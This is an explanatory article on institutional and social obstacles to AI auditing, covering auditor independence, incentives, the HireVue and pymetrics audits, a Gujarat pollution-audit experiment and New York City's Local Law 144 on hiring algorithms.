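# Institutional and social obstacles to AI auditing: incentives, accountability gaps and missing standards

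## What an AI audit is and what it needs in order to work

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements, by someone whose conclusion other people will rely on. The requirements are called the audit criteria, and the organisation being examined is called the auditee. Audits are long established in finance, healthcare and food safety but new in AI. Journalists and academics drew attention to AI audits in the second half of the 2010s, when they tested criminal risk scores and facial recognition software and found higher error rates for some groups than for others. Since then, consultancies have begun selling AI audits, large technology companies have set up their own audit teams, and legislators in New York City and the European Union have required audits for certain systems.

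These audits are hard partly for technical reasons, but other difficulties would remain even if every model were easy to test. The organization being audited often picks and pays the auditor and controls what the auditor sees, experts disagree about what counts as passing, and often nobody has to act on a bad result.

### Audits, tests, reviews and impact assessments

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) observes that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms. An evaluation measures some property of a system or an organisation. A verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. An assessment does either or both. An audit is an assessment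 in which a qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance, meaning a degree of confidence that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the standard.

A benchmark test, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and receives a score, is an evaluation but usually not an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call an evaluation an audit only if it has a named target, stated expectations, and the aim of holding someone accountable. A paper that measures fairness in the abstract does not qualify, but the same measurement can become part of an audit once somebody names the product and the score it has to reach. Bogen adds that evaluators should set that score before they run the test, so that they can't fit it to the result.

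An internal review, in which developers check their own work, is not independent enough to count as an audit. Birhane and colleagues do accept work by a company's own employees as an audit if those employees are adequately separate from the team that built the system. An impact assessment is a more open-ended study of whom a system might harm and how. A company typically carries one out before launch, and it may not have to produce a pass or fail result. An auditor can later check whether the company did the assessment properly.

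### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually divided into first-party, second-party and third-party audits. A bakery owner who checks the fridge temperatures each evening is conducting a first-party audit. If a supermarket that buys the bread sends its own inspector, that is a second-party audit, because the supermarket has a stake in the bakery. The city's food inspector conducts a third-party audit. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) uses this division.

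Sources disagree about how to classify an auditor hired by the organisation it audits, such as a hygiene firm that a bakery hires to issue a certificate. ISO classes certification as third-party. Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, class contractors as second parties and keep "third party" for people who have no contract with the auditee. Birhane and colleagues go further and call anyone with such a contract an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" whom large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act.

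Under the looser usage, a company can choose and pay its auditor and still truthfully advertise a third-party audit, which is roughly what critics held against the hiring-software firm pymetrics. Under the stricter usage, a paid contractor is a second party, so anyone reading a press release can at least tell from the label that the company paid the auditor.

### The chain of conditions

Accountants have already worked out what an engagement of this kind must contain. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes three parties: a practitioner who gives the conclusion, a responsible party who answers for the information being examined, and the intended users of the report. The other four required elements are a suitable subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Criteria are suitable when they are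 relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

That list takes for granted two things that a large company's accounts normally have and an AI system often lacks, namely a reason for the audit to happen at all and somebody with the power to act on it. With those added, an AI audit needs:

- a duty, or some other reason, to undergo it;
- an independent and competent auditor;
- access to the system and its records;
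- agreed criteria;
- a published result;
- someone who acts on the result.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan, and residents of the poorer half of the city suspect that it treats them unfairly. If no law requires an audit, the bank's lawyers may advise against one because a finding of discrimination could end up in court, and the residents learn nothing. If the law does require an audit, the bank may hire a firm that has never tested a credit model and wants its contract renewed, and the residents get a mild opinion that tells them little. Even a better auditor couldn't investigate the complaint if the bank handed over only the files of successful applicants, because the complaint concerns the people it turned down.

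Even a good auditor with access to every file needs agreed criteria. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each half of the city, and 700 of them in the richer half would repay, against 500 in the poorer half. In both halves, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. It therefore approves 630 + 30 = 660 people in the richer half and 450 + 50 = 500 in the poorer half. The model passes one test of fairness, equalized odds, which requires that reliable borrowers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that unreliable borrowers do too. It fails another, the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb from hiring under which the lower group's overall approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher group's, because 500/660 is about 76%. The auditor could truthfully report either result, and a bank that chooses the test after seeing the numbers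 will choose equalized odds.

Even if the criteria are settled in advance, the bank can keep the report private and tell its customers only that experts have examined the model. That comes close to audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence allows. If the bank does publish a damning report, it can still carry on lending as before if no regulator has power over the model and no customer can sue. The residents then face an accountability gap, in which the failure is public but no one can make the bank answer for it.

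None of these breaks is unique to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) points to precedents in other industries: auditors were compromised because the auditee chose or paid them, auditors struggled to get access, performance standards were vague, and nondisclosure agreements kept findings confidential.

### Technical, institutional and social obstacles

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), by a study group at the University of Tokyo, examines from the auditor's side why AI audits are so difficult to carry out. It divides the obstacles into technical, institutional and social ones, a division it credits to earlier work by Mökander and colleagues, and then discusses five factors that fall roughly under those headings.

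The technical obstacles come from how developers build the systems. An auditor can check conventional software against the correct output for each input, but a machine-learning model has no such specification. Training may include random elements, so repeating the same method can produce a different model. A system that keeps learning may also behave differently by the time anyone relies on the audit.

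The group found that by September 2023 nobody had established general AI-specific standards for auditors' qualifications or audit procedures. Auditors had to design their own procedures and then judge the results. The scope of the audit was also uncertain. A single system may involve an outside vendor, its subcontractor, public code libraries and the people who labelled the training data. Contracts can make it hard for an auditor to reach all of them, and it may be unclear who pays for the attempt.

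One social obstacle is that the public may expect an audit to guarantee that a system is safe and always right, while sometimes the auditor can vouch only for the company's internal controls (its rules and procedures, and whether staff follow them). Another is that few people know enough about auditing, machine learning, law and ethics to audit AI systems. Companies also have little reason to buy an expensive audit when the law doesn't require one.

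Auditors may also have little reason to sell AI audits. Ema and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor who gives a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, which then causes an accident. The auditor could face a claim far larger than the fee, and the group expects few outside auditors to accept work on those terms. They suggest considering liability exemptions or insurance.

Three of the six authors list an affiliation with Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, an audit firm with an interest in such exemptions. The economic point still seems right. But if auditors are exempt and the injured person cannot recover from the developer either, that person bears the loss. Brundage and colleagues try to meet both concerns with a targeted safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith conduct within set rules. It would protect auditors only if they followed established best practice, and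 its drafters would have to avoid leaving a liability gap.

### What surveys of the field found

Three studies from 2022 to 2024 give some idea of where audits failed in practice. Very little law on AI auditing was in force at the time, so their figures are best treated as historical.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most of the detailed questions went to fewer than 50 people, largely in the United States and Europe. Seven percent of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 1% of all respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient.

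In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors (65%) had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time. About 80% of auditors had at least once recommended changes that the auditee did not make, which does not mean that companies ignored 80% of recommendations. When asked for a link to their work, only four of 43 auditors supplied audit results. And while 41% of respondents called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, only two (4%) documented having done so. Confidentiality agreements may account for some of that gap.

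The interviews help explain why many audits never began. Several interviewees described company lawyers who preferred not to know whether a model discriminated, because ignorance seemed to offer some legal protection.

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools, including checklists and statements of principle as well as software. Roughly 190 of the tools helped auditors set or manage standards and about 120 helped them measure performance. Two helped them communicate results, and 13 or 14 supported advocacy for change afterwards. Despite the number of standards tools, practitioners complained that the available frameworks were too vague, or that they covered fairness and neglected everything else. They also struggled to get access, and one auditor at a civil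 society group said that companies usually let in people who were willing to say nice things about the technology.

In *AI auditing*, the same five researchers, Birhane and colleagues, then examined what audits had achieved. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and corporate reports. They concluded that only a subset had led to the accountability their authors wanted, but gave no percentage. Journalism had the best results. Reporting by The Markup and ProPublica, two American investigative outlets, contributed to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients, and to a settlement that stopped Facebook from using a special audience tool for housing advertisements.

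The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics, because Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings widely but chose the two news outlets for their prominence. They also acknowledge that an academic audit's influence often shows only years later. Their explanation is more persuasive than the ranking. Audits tended to have an effect when they named a particular company or product, made specific demands and reached people who could press for them. These features mattered more than whether the auditor came from inside or outside the company.

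### What has changed since

Organizations first need a reason to undergo an audit, and law has done the most to provide one. New York City now requires yearly audits of AI hiring tools, and the Digital Services Act requires them of very large online platforms. Commercial pressure is growing as well. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors ask for assurance evidence during due diligence and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage.

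Standards have developed more slowly, and so has accreditation, the formal recognition that an auditor is competent and impartial. In 2025 the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, began assessing firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate covers the organisation's management system, so the bank's customers could not tell from it alone whether the loan model was fair. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by DSIT the same year, still listed quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems and proposed working towards a recognised profession of AI assurers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues had earlier found little support for formal accreditation, which 75 of their respondents ranked last among regulatory priorities. The researchers themselves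 thought it worth considering, but warned that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out the journalists and community groups who had exposed harmful systems.

A legal duty also leaves open who will decide what an audit consists of. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and investors will decide much of this, bringing their own professional habits. Developers of the most capable AI models keep a good deal of control over their own audits. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that these companies usually granted access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw. They also found that the companies could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published.

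## HireVue and pymetrics: audits commissioned by the company being audited

Under the auditee-pays model, an organisation chooses its own auditor and pays for the audit. Two American sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, commissioned such audits in 2020, before any law required them to, and published the results early in 2021. Both audits were favourable, but they had little else in common, largely because the two companies had agreed very different terms with their auditors.

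### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that interviews job applicants by video and scores them. By early 2021 it had more than 700 customers, and critics had objected for over a year to its scoring people partly on their facial movements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2021), had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

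HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written a well-known book criticizing harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's software, its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and game performance on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked the candidates. The top candidates advanced to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

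ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. Its staff read HireVue's documents and interviewed the company's teams, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked how the software could fail, sorted the answers on a grid, and discussed with HireVue which concerns to tackle. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* (2021) points out that ORCAA's report contains no analysis of code or training data.

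The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a new employee's sales. It also did not examine whether people with high scores go on to do the job well. ORCAA asked only whether the software gave candidates the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given them. If those reviewers marked people down for an accent, software that accurately copied their scoring would do the same. HireVue was still studying the effect of accents when the report came out.

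ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also recorded concerns, at least one of which led to a change. About 5% of videos contained too little material for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to human reviewers. During the audit, the company found that it referred candidates from some ethnic groups more often, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA gave no figures on how those candidates fared afterwards, and it took HireVue's word that the company had made the reported changes.

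In a press release on 12 January, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". ORCAA had written "the assessments", referring to the ready-made ones. The release did mention early-career candidates, but it called them a "representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. Readers had to accept a legal agreement before downloading the report. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, published in Fast Company, the policy researcher Alex Engler (2021) accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. He could not quote the supporting passages because he had been required to promise not to share the report.

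HireVue rejected the criticism. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the report was publicly available, that the press release had named the specific use, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. She also said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, while Engler believed that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination. ORCAA's report does little to settle this disagreement. It mentions only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, and O'Neil would not discuss the audit.

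### Pymetrics and Northeastern University

Pymetrics used twelve computer games to screen job applicants. An employer's best current staff, typically 50 to 100 people, played the games, and a model then identified applicants who played like them. The company promised that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule. It tested each model on earlier players, usually more than 10,000, who had voluntarily reported their race and gender.

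In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University, whose computer scientists examined that promise over the summer. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the five questions they set out to answer:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or gender as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data?
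- Do human checks stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing an unfair model?
- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test?

The contract also put some questions outside the audit, including the choice of the four-fifths rule and the list of groups to compare. The researchers agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender. A model could therefore clear the rule's 80% threshold while passing Black women at only two thirds of the rate of White men. For example, if it passes 60 of 100 White men, 50 of 100 White women, 50 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women, then women pass at 45% and men at 55%, a ratio of 82%. The ratio between Black and White applicants is also 82%. Pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations, but according to the paper, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard absent from the regulations could have exposed the company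 to legal disputes.

The researchers did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. This omission matters a lot to employers and applicants, because a tool that picked people at random would normally pass the four-fifths rule too.

The researchers took more care than ORCAA to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in full, before seeing any findings. The researchers did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also posted the contract, the budget and an agreement in which he promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

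Pymetrics supplied code from seven completed projects, five of which it had picked at random, and the full data from one. The code applied the rule correctly and the models did not use race or gender as inputs. The researchers tried to produce a biased model that the software would accept, and failed. But they found that the software did not prevent an employee from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers thought reasonable.

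Missing data was a subtler risk. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players, but the pattern of gaps differed between demographic groups. The researchers tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their final report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits on scope. They had assumed that the company gave them genuine material, although they watched an employee build and release a model.

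The academic paper was criticised for its ties to pymetrics, a problem that its technical work could not resolve. Four of its eight authors worked for the company, including the chief executive, though a note in the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made the paper the main example in their critique of corporate influence on the conference that published it. They drew a comparison with medicine and public health, where conflicts of interest are well known to arise when companies fund evaluations of their own products. They also argued that the conference neglected the people whom algorithms harm most. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, argued in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without common standards neither company's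 report was an audit, only "a consulting gig".

Wilson and his co-authors had conceded in the paper that being paid raised legitimate concerns about their objectivity. But they argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and universities would end up exploiting graduate students. That is a reasonable defence of taking a fee, but it does less to justify letting the company rule out certain questions. The researchers published the contract, so everyone could see which questions were excluded, but those questions remained unanswered.

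### How the paying company shapes the result

A company can influence an audit without anyone lying, starting with its choice of auditor. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that an algorithm audit was at that time whatever the chosen auditor offered. One firm might test code across all of a company's products, another might test a single product, and a third might interview people. The third is unlikely to discover a coding error, so a company that hires it is less likely to receive a report of one.

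Opinion shopping means looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable report. It can work even if every auditor is sincere, because lenient auditors win more contracts than strict ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down companies that demanded to review her audits before publication. Those companies could still hire someone else. There is no sign that HireVue or pymetrics shopped for a lenient auditor. O'Neil was a prominent critic of algorithms, and the Northeastern team had a long record of auditing large platforms.

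The company then negotiates the scope. Pymetrics had sensible reasons for each exclusion, and HireVue's auditors may well have wanted a narrow case. Whatever the motive, a clean result covers only what the auditors examined. A company can also split its audit work among several auditors. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, told customers that HireVue had hired others to examine its occupational psychology and the delivery of its assessments.

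A company that decides when to be audited can also withdraw its most criticised feature first, then release the report when good news is most useful. HireVue stopped putting facial analysis into new assessments early in 2020, and ORCAA carried out its audit that April and May. HireVue published the result in January 2021, on the day it announced the end of facial analysis.

Confidentiality terms determine who can check an audit's conclusions. Pymetrics kept its code and data secret and had one section of the final report redacted, but the researchers could speak freely about the rest. The Markup found that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports. If ten companies commission audits and only the three with good results release them, the public sees only good results.

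The HireVue case shows how publicity can lead to audit-washing even when the auditor is honest. ORCAA stated the limits of its work plainly on the first page. HireVue's press release included the favourable finding but left out most of the limits, which made a narrow audit look like evidence about the company's assessments in general. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied any mischaracterisation, but other auditors were unhappy. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, said that HireVue had turned thoughtful analysis into marketing and undermined the whole field.

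### What a lenient report is worth

Engler returned to the two cases in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* and noted that the more thorough audit came from academics with other income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depended on client fees. Two cases can't prove that money made the difference, but such a firm has an incentive to go easy on its clients.

Suppose an auditor could earn $200,000 in profit from future contracts with a client. The auditor has a 40% chance of getting that work after a strict report and a 90% chance after a lenient one, so leniency adds (0.9 − 0.4) × $200,000 = $100,000 in expected profit. If anyone exposes the lenient report, the auditor loses $1 million in damages and lost business. The chance of exposure is only 5%, so the expected cost is $50,000, and the auditor still gains $50,000 on average by being lenient.

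| Change | Gain from leniency | Expected cost | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $50,000 | Lenient |
| Client pays the current fee in advance | $100,000 | $50,000 | Lenient |
| Future contracts double in value | $200,000 | $50,000 | Lenient |
| Re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Strict |
| The loss on exposure rises to $3 million | $100,000 | $150,000 | Strict |
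| An outside body assigns auditors, whatever they reported before | $0 | $50,000 | Strict |

Payment in advance, one of the Northeastern safeguards, protects an auditor's current fee but not its chance of another contract. It probably worked better for academics than it would for a consultancy, because the academics depended less on repeat business. Higher fees worsen the problem as long as the client chooses the auditor. Larger penalties reverse the auditor's choice, but they may also drive careful auditors out of the market, as the Tokyo study group feared. In 2021 the penalty was close to zero. Engler pointed out that if a court found discrimination in software that an auditor had cleared, the auditor would share no liability unless a contract required it.

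### The experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested several of these changes together. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. The rules looked strict on paper, because the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

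Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, against an average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
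- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules and found that auditors there were giving the regulator badly wrong information. The auditors reported 7% of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, as above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The usual fee did not cover the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

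The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly five in 100 readings. Pollution fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

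Because the treated plants got all the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would achieve little if auditors still won clients by being known as lenient. That reputation may also explain why the three-year limit had not solved the problem, since a lenient firm that had to leave one plant could find work at another.

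### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in both markets. The same firms behaved differently under different rules, which is strong evidence that incentives matter. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in ways that would make the Gujarat reforms harder to copy.

An audit can be re-checked only if it tested something definite. Gujarat's legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment. A second team could similarly rerun the pymetrics tests on the same code and data to see whether the pass rates matched, but it could not expect identical answers from repeating ORCAA's interviews. If auditors' pay depended on re-checks, they might stick to questions with a numerical answer and avoid asking whether a game can identify a good employee.

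Random assignment requires a legal duty to be audited, because a company that volunteers for an audit can cancel if it dislikes the auditor. This applies both to sellers of hiring software and to frontier developers that choose their own evaluators. New York City now requires audits of hiring tools, and Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for government-mandated AI audits by professional auditors under public oversight. There must also be enough competent firms to assign. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, while Chowdhury counted only 10 to 20 reputable firms offering algorithmic reviews in 2021.

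The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that penalized plants. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. A software company that faces no comparable threat might receive a more accurate report and still leave its product unchanged.

### The case for letting companies pay

The auditee-pays model has advantages. It can give auditors access quickly. Northeastern signed its contract in March 2020 and had examined confidential source code by the end of the summer. Outsiders testing the games from a job applicant's screen could not have seen that code or the checklist that guarded against human error. Pymetrics also paid for the computing. Without a company's money, the researchers would have needed a grant or worked unpaid.

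Voluntary audits can also teach a company something. Zuloaga told Fortune (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021) that some groups of candidates might be less comfortable with a software interview, and that minority candidates might need more encouragement to finish one. ORCAA gave HireVue credit for commissioning an audit when most companies did not. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers preferred not to know what an audit would find. A company with no say over the auditor would have even more reason to refuse.

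A good audit report also helps with sales. In HR Brew's *Eliminating bias from automated recruiting is easier said than done* (2022), Parker and pymetrics's chief executive, Frida Polli, both said audits had helped build trust. HireVue kept commissioning them. In April 2021 it publicised a review by the psychologist Richard Landers, who had read close to 1,000 pages of its documentation, and its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes third-party audits as routine. But the prospect of sales gives companies a reason to commission thorough audits only if customers can tell them from superficial ones, and in 2021 both were called audits.

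Most of these benefits come from the company's money and cooperation, and a company can provide both without picking the auditor. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the work. The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors report more honestly under such an arrangement when someone also re-checks their work. But the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether companies would accept the cost.

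## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The audits of HireVue and pymetrics were voluntary. In 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers still choose and pay their auditors. They also decide whether their own software falls under the law, which makes it very hard for anyone else to tell who is complying.

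### What the law requires

The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score or classify candidates and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Under the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a tool can count at any stage of hiring or promotion, including the first screening of applications. Using a tool to search a bank of old CVs or invite people to apply does not count, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

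An employer that uses such a tool for a job based at a New York office must:

- have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit every year;
- publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool will assess.

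The audit has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Pymetrics had excluded such combinations from its own audit. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. Applicants can ask for a different assessment, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so nobody knows how large a fine could become. Applicants cannot sue under the law themselves.

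### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 40 of the women, for selection rates of 30% and 20%. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so men have an impact ratio of 1 and women have a ratio of 20/30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though it does not prove discrimination.

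Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. In that case the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 110 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women score above it. The rates are 55% and 45%, so the women's ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 40 scorers, and 28 of them are men and 12 are women, the interview rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43, but the published figure is still 0.82.

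In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that the required measures often do not reflect how employers use the tools. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one, usually because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In the first example, dividing by the 25% rate for all 400 applicants would have raised the women's ratio to exactly 0.8.

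### A formula without a passing score

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against fixed, public requirements and reaches a definite conclusion. They also want auditors to be accredited and results to be published. All six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that performs audits under the New York law.

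Local Law 144 meets only part of that description. It prescribes a calculation and requires a published summary, but the city does not approve auditors and has set no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. DCWP reminds employers that other laws still prohibit discrimination, but leaves them to work out what those laws require.

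An auditor can therefore report a pass only on some other question. Lam and colleagues prefer a method in which the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the evidence against the criteria. They argue that auditors judge testing more impartially when they have not done it themselves. A pass under this method means that the company tested its tool properly, but a job applicant could easily read it as a finding that the tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that awarded passes even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

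Missing data on applicants' race or sex can substantially change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, giving women a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 54/250, or 21.6%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.39. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 83% of which were missing race or sex for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, as they acknowledge, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

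The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense in a small sample, because if only five people from a group apply, one more selection changes the group's rate by 20 percentage points. But because the threshold is a share of the data rather than a number of people, an auditor with data on a million applicants could omit a group of 19,999, which is easily large enough for a reliable ratio. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of the ratios in the reports they examined were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

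Employers also have a good deal of freedom over the data. They can limit it to one region or period if the summary explains why, combine their records with those of other employers, or use test data when they have too few records of their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random number function to make up the applicants' scores. They also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all appeared to have relied partly on the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The law allows this kind of pooling, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

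### Employers' objections and the city's reply

The department proposed its first rules in September 2022 and revised them twice after public hearings, as CIO Dive reported. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 comments from the last round. Hiring platforms and software vendors called the law too broad and onerous. One vendor complained that ten days' notice would burden employers, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups thought the law too narrow, and some wanted to scrap it.

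The city kept the requirement for an independent auditor but made the notice requirement easy to meet. An employer can post one general notice on the careers page of its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any job it advertises later. The city also kept the words "substantially assists", as industry wanted, although civil society groups had asked it to remove them. Under the final rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

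Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If one gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and work experience and references 30% each, the law applies. If the other gives the score 30%, experience 40% and references 30%, it doesn't have to have the software audited or notify applicants. Outsiders can't check these weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't apply. People who had followed the drafting told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

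The department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, defended its approach before the city council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said the department had tried to balance the needs of businesses against the rights of applicants, and had met auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates. She also said it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the job.

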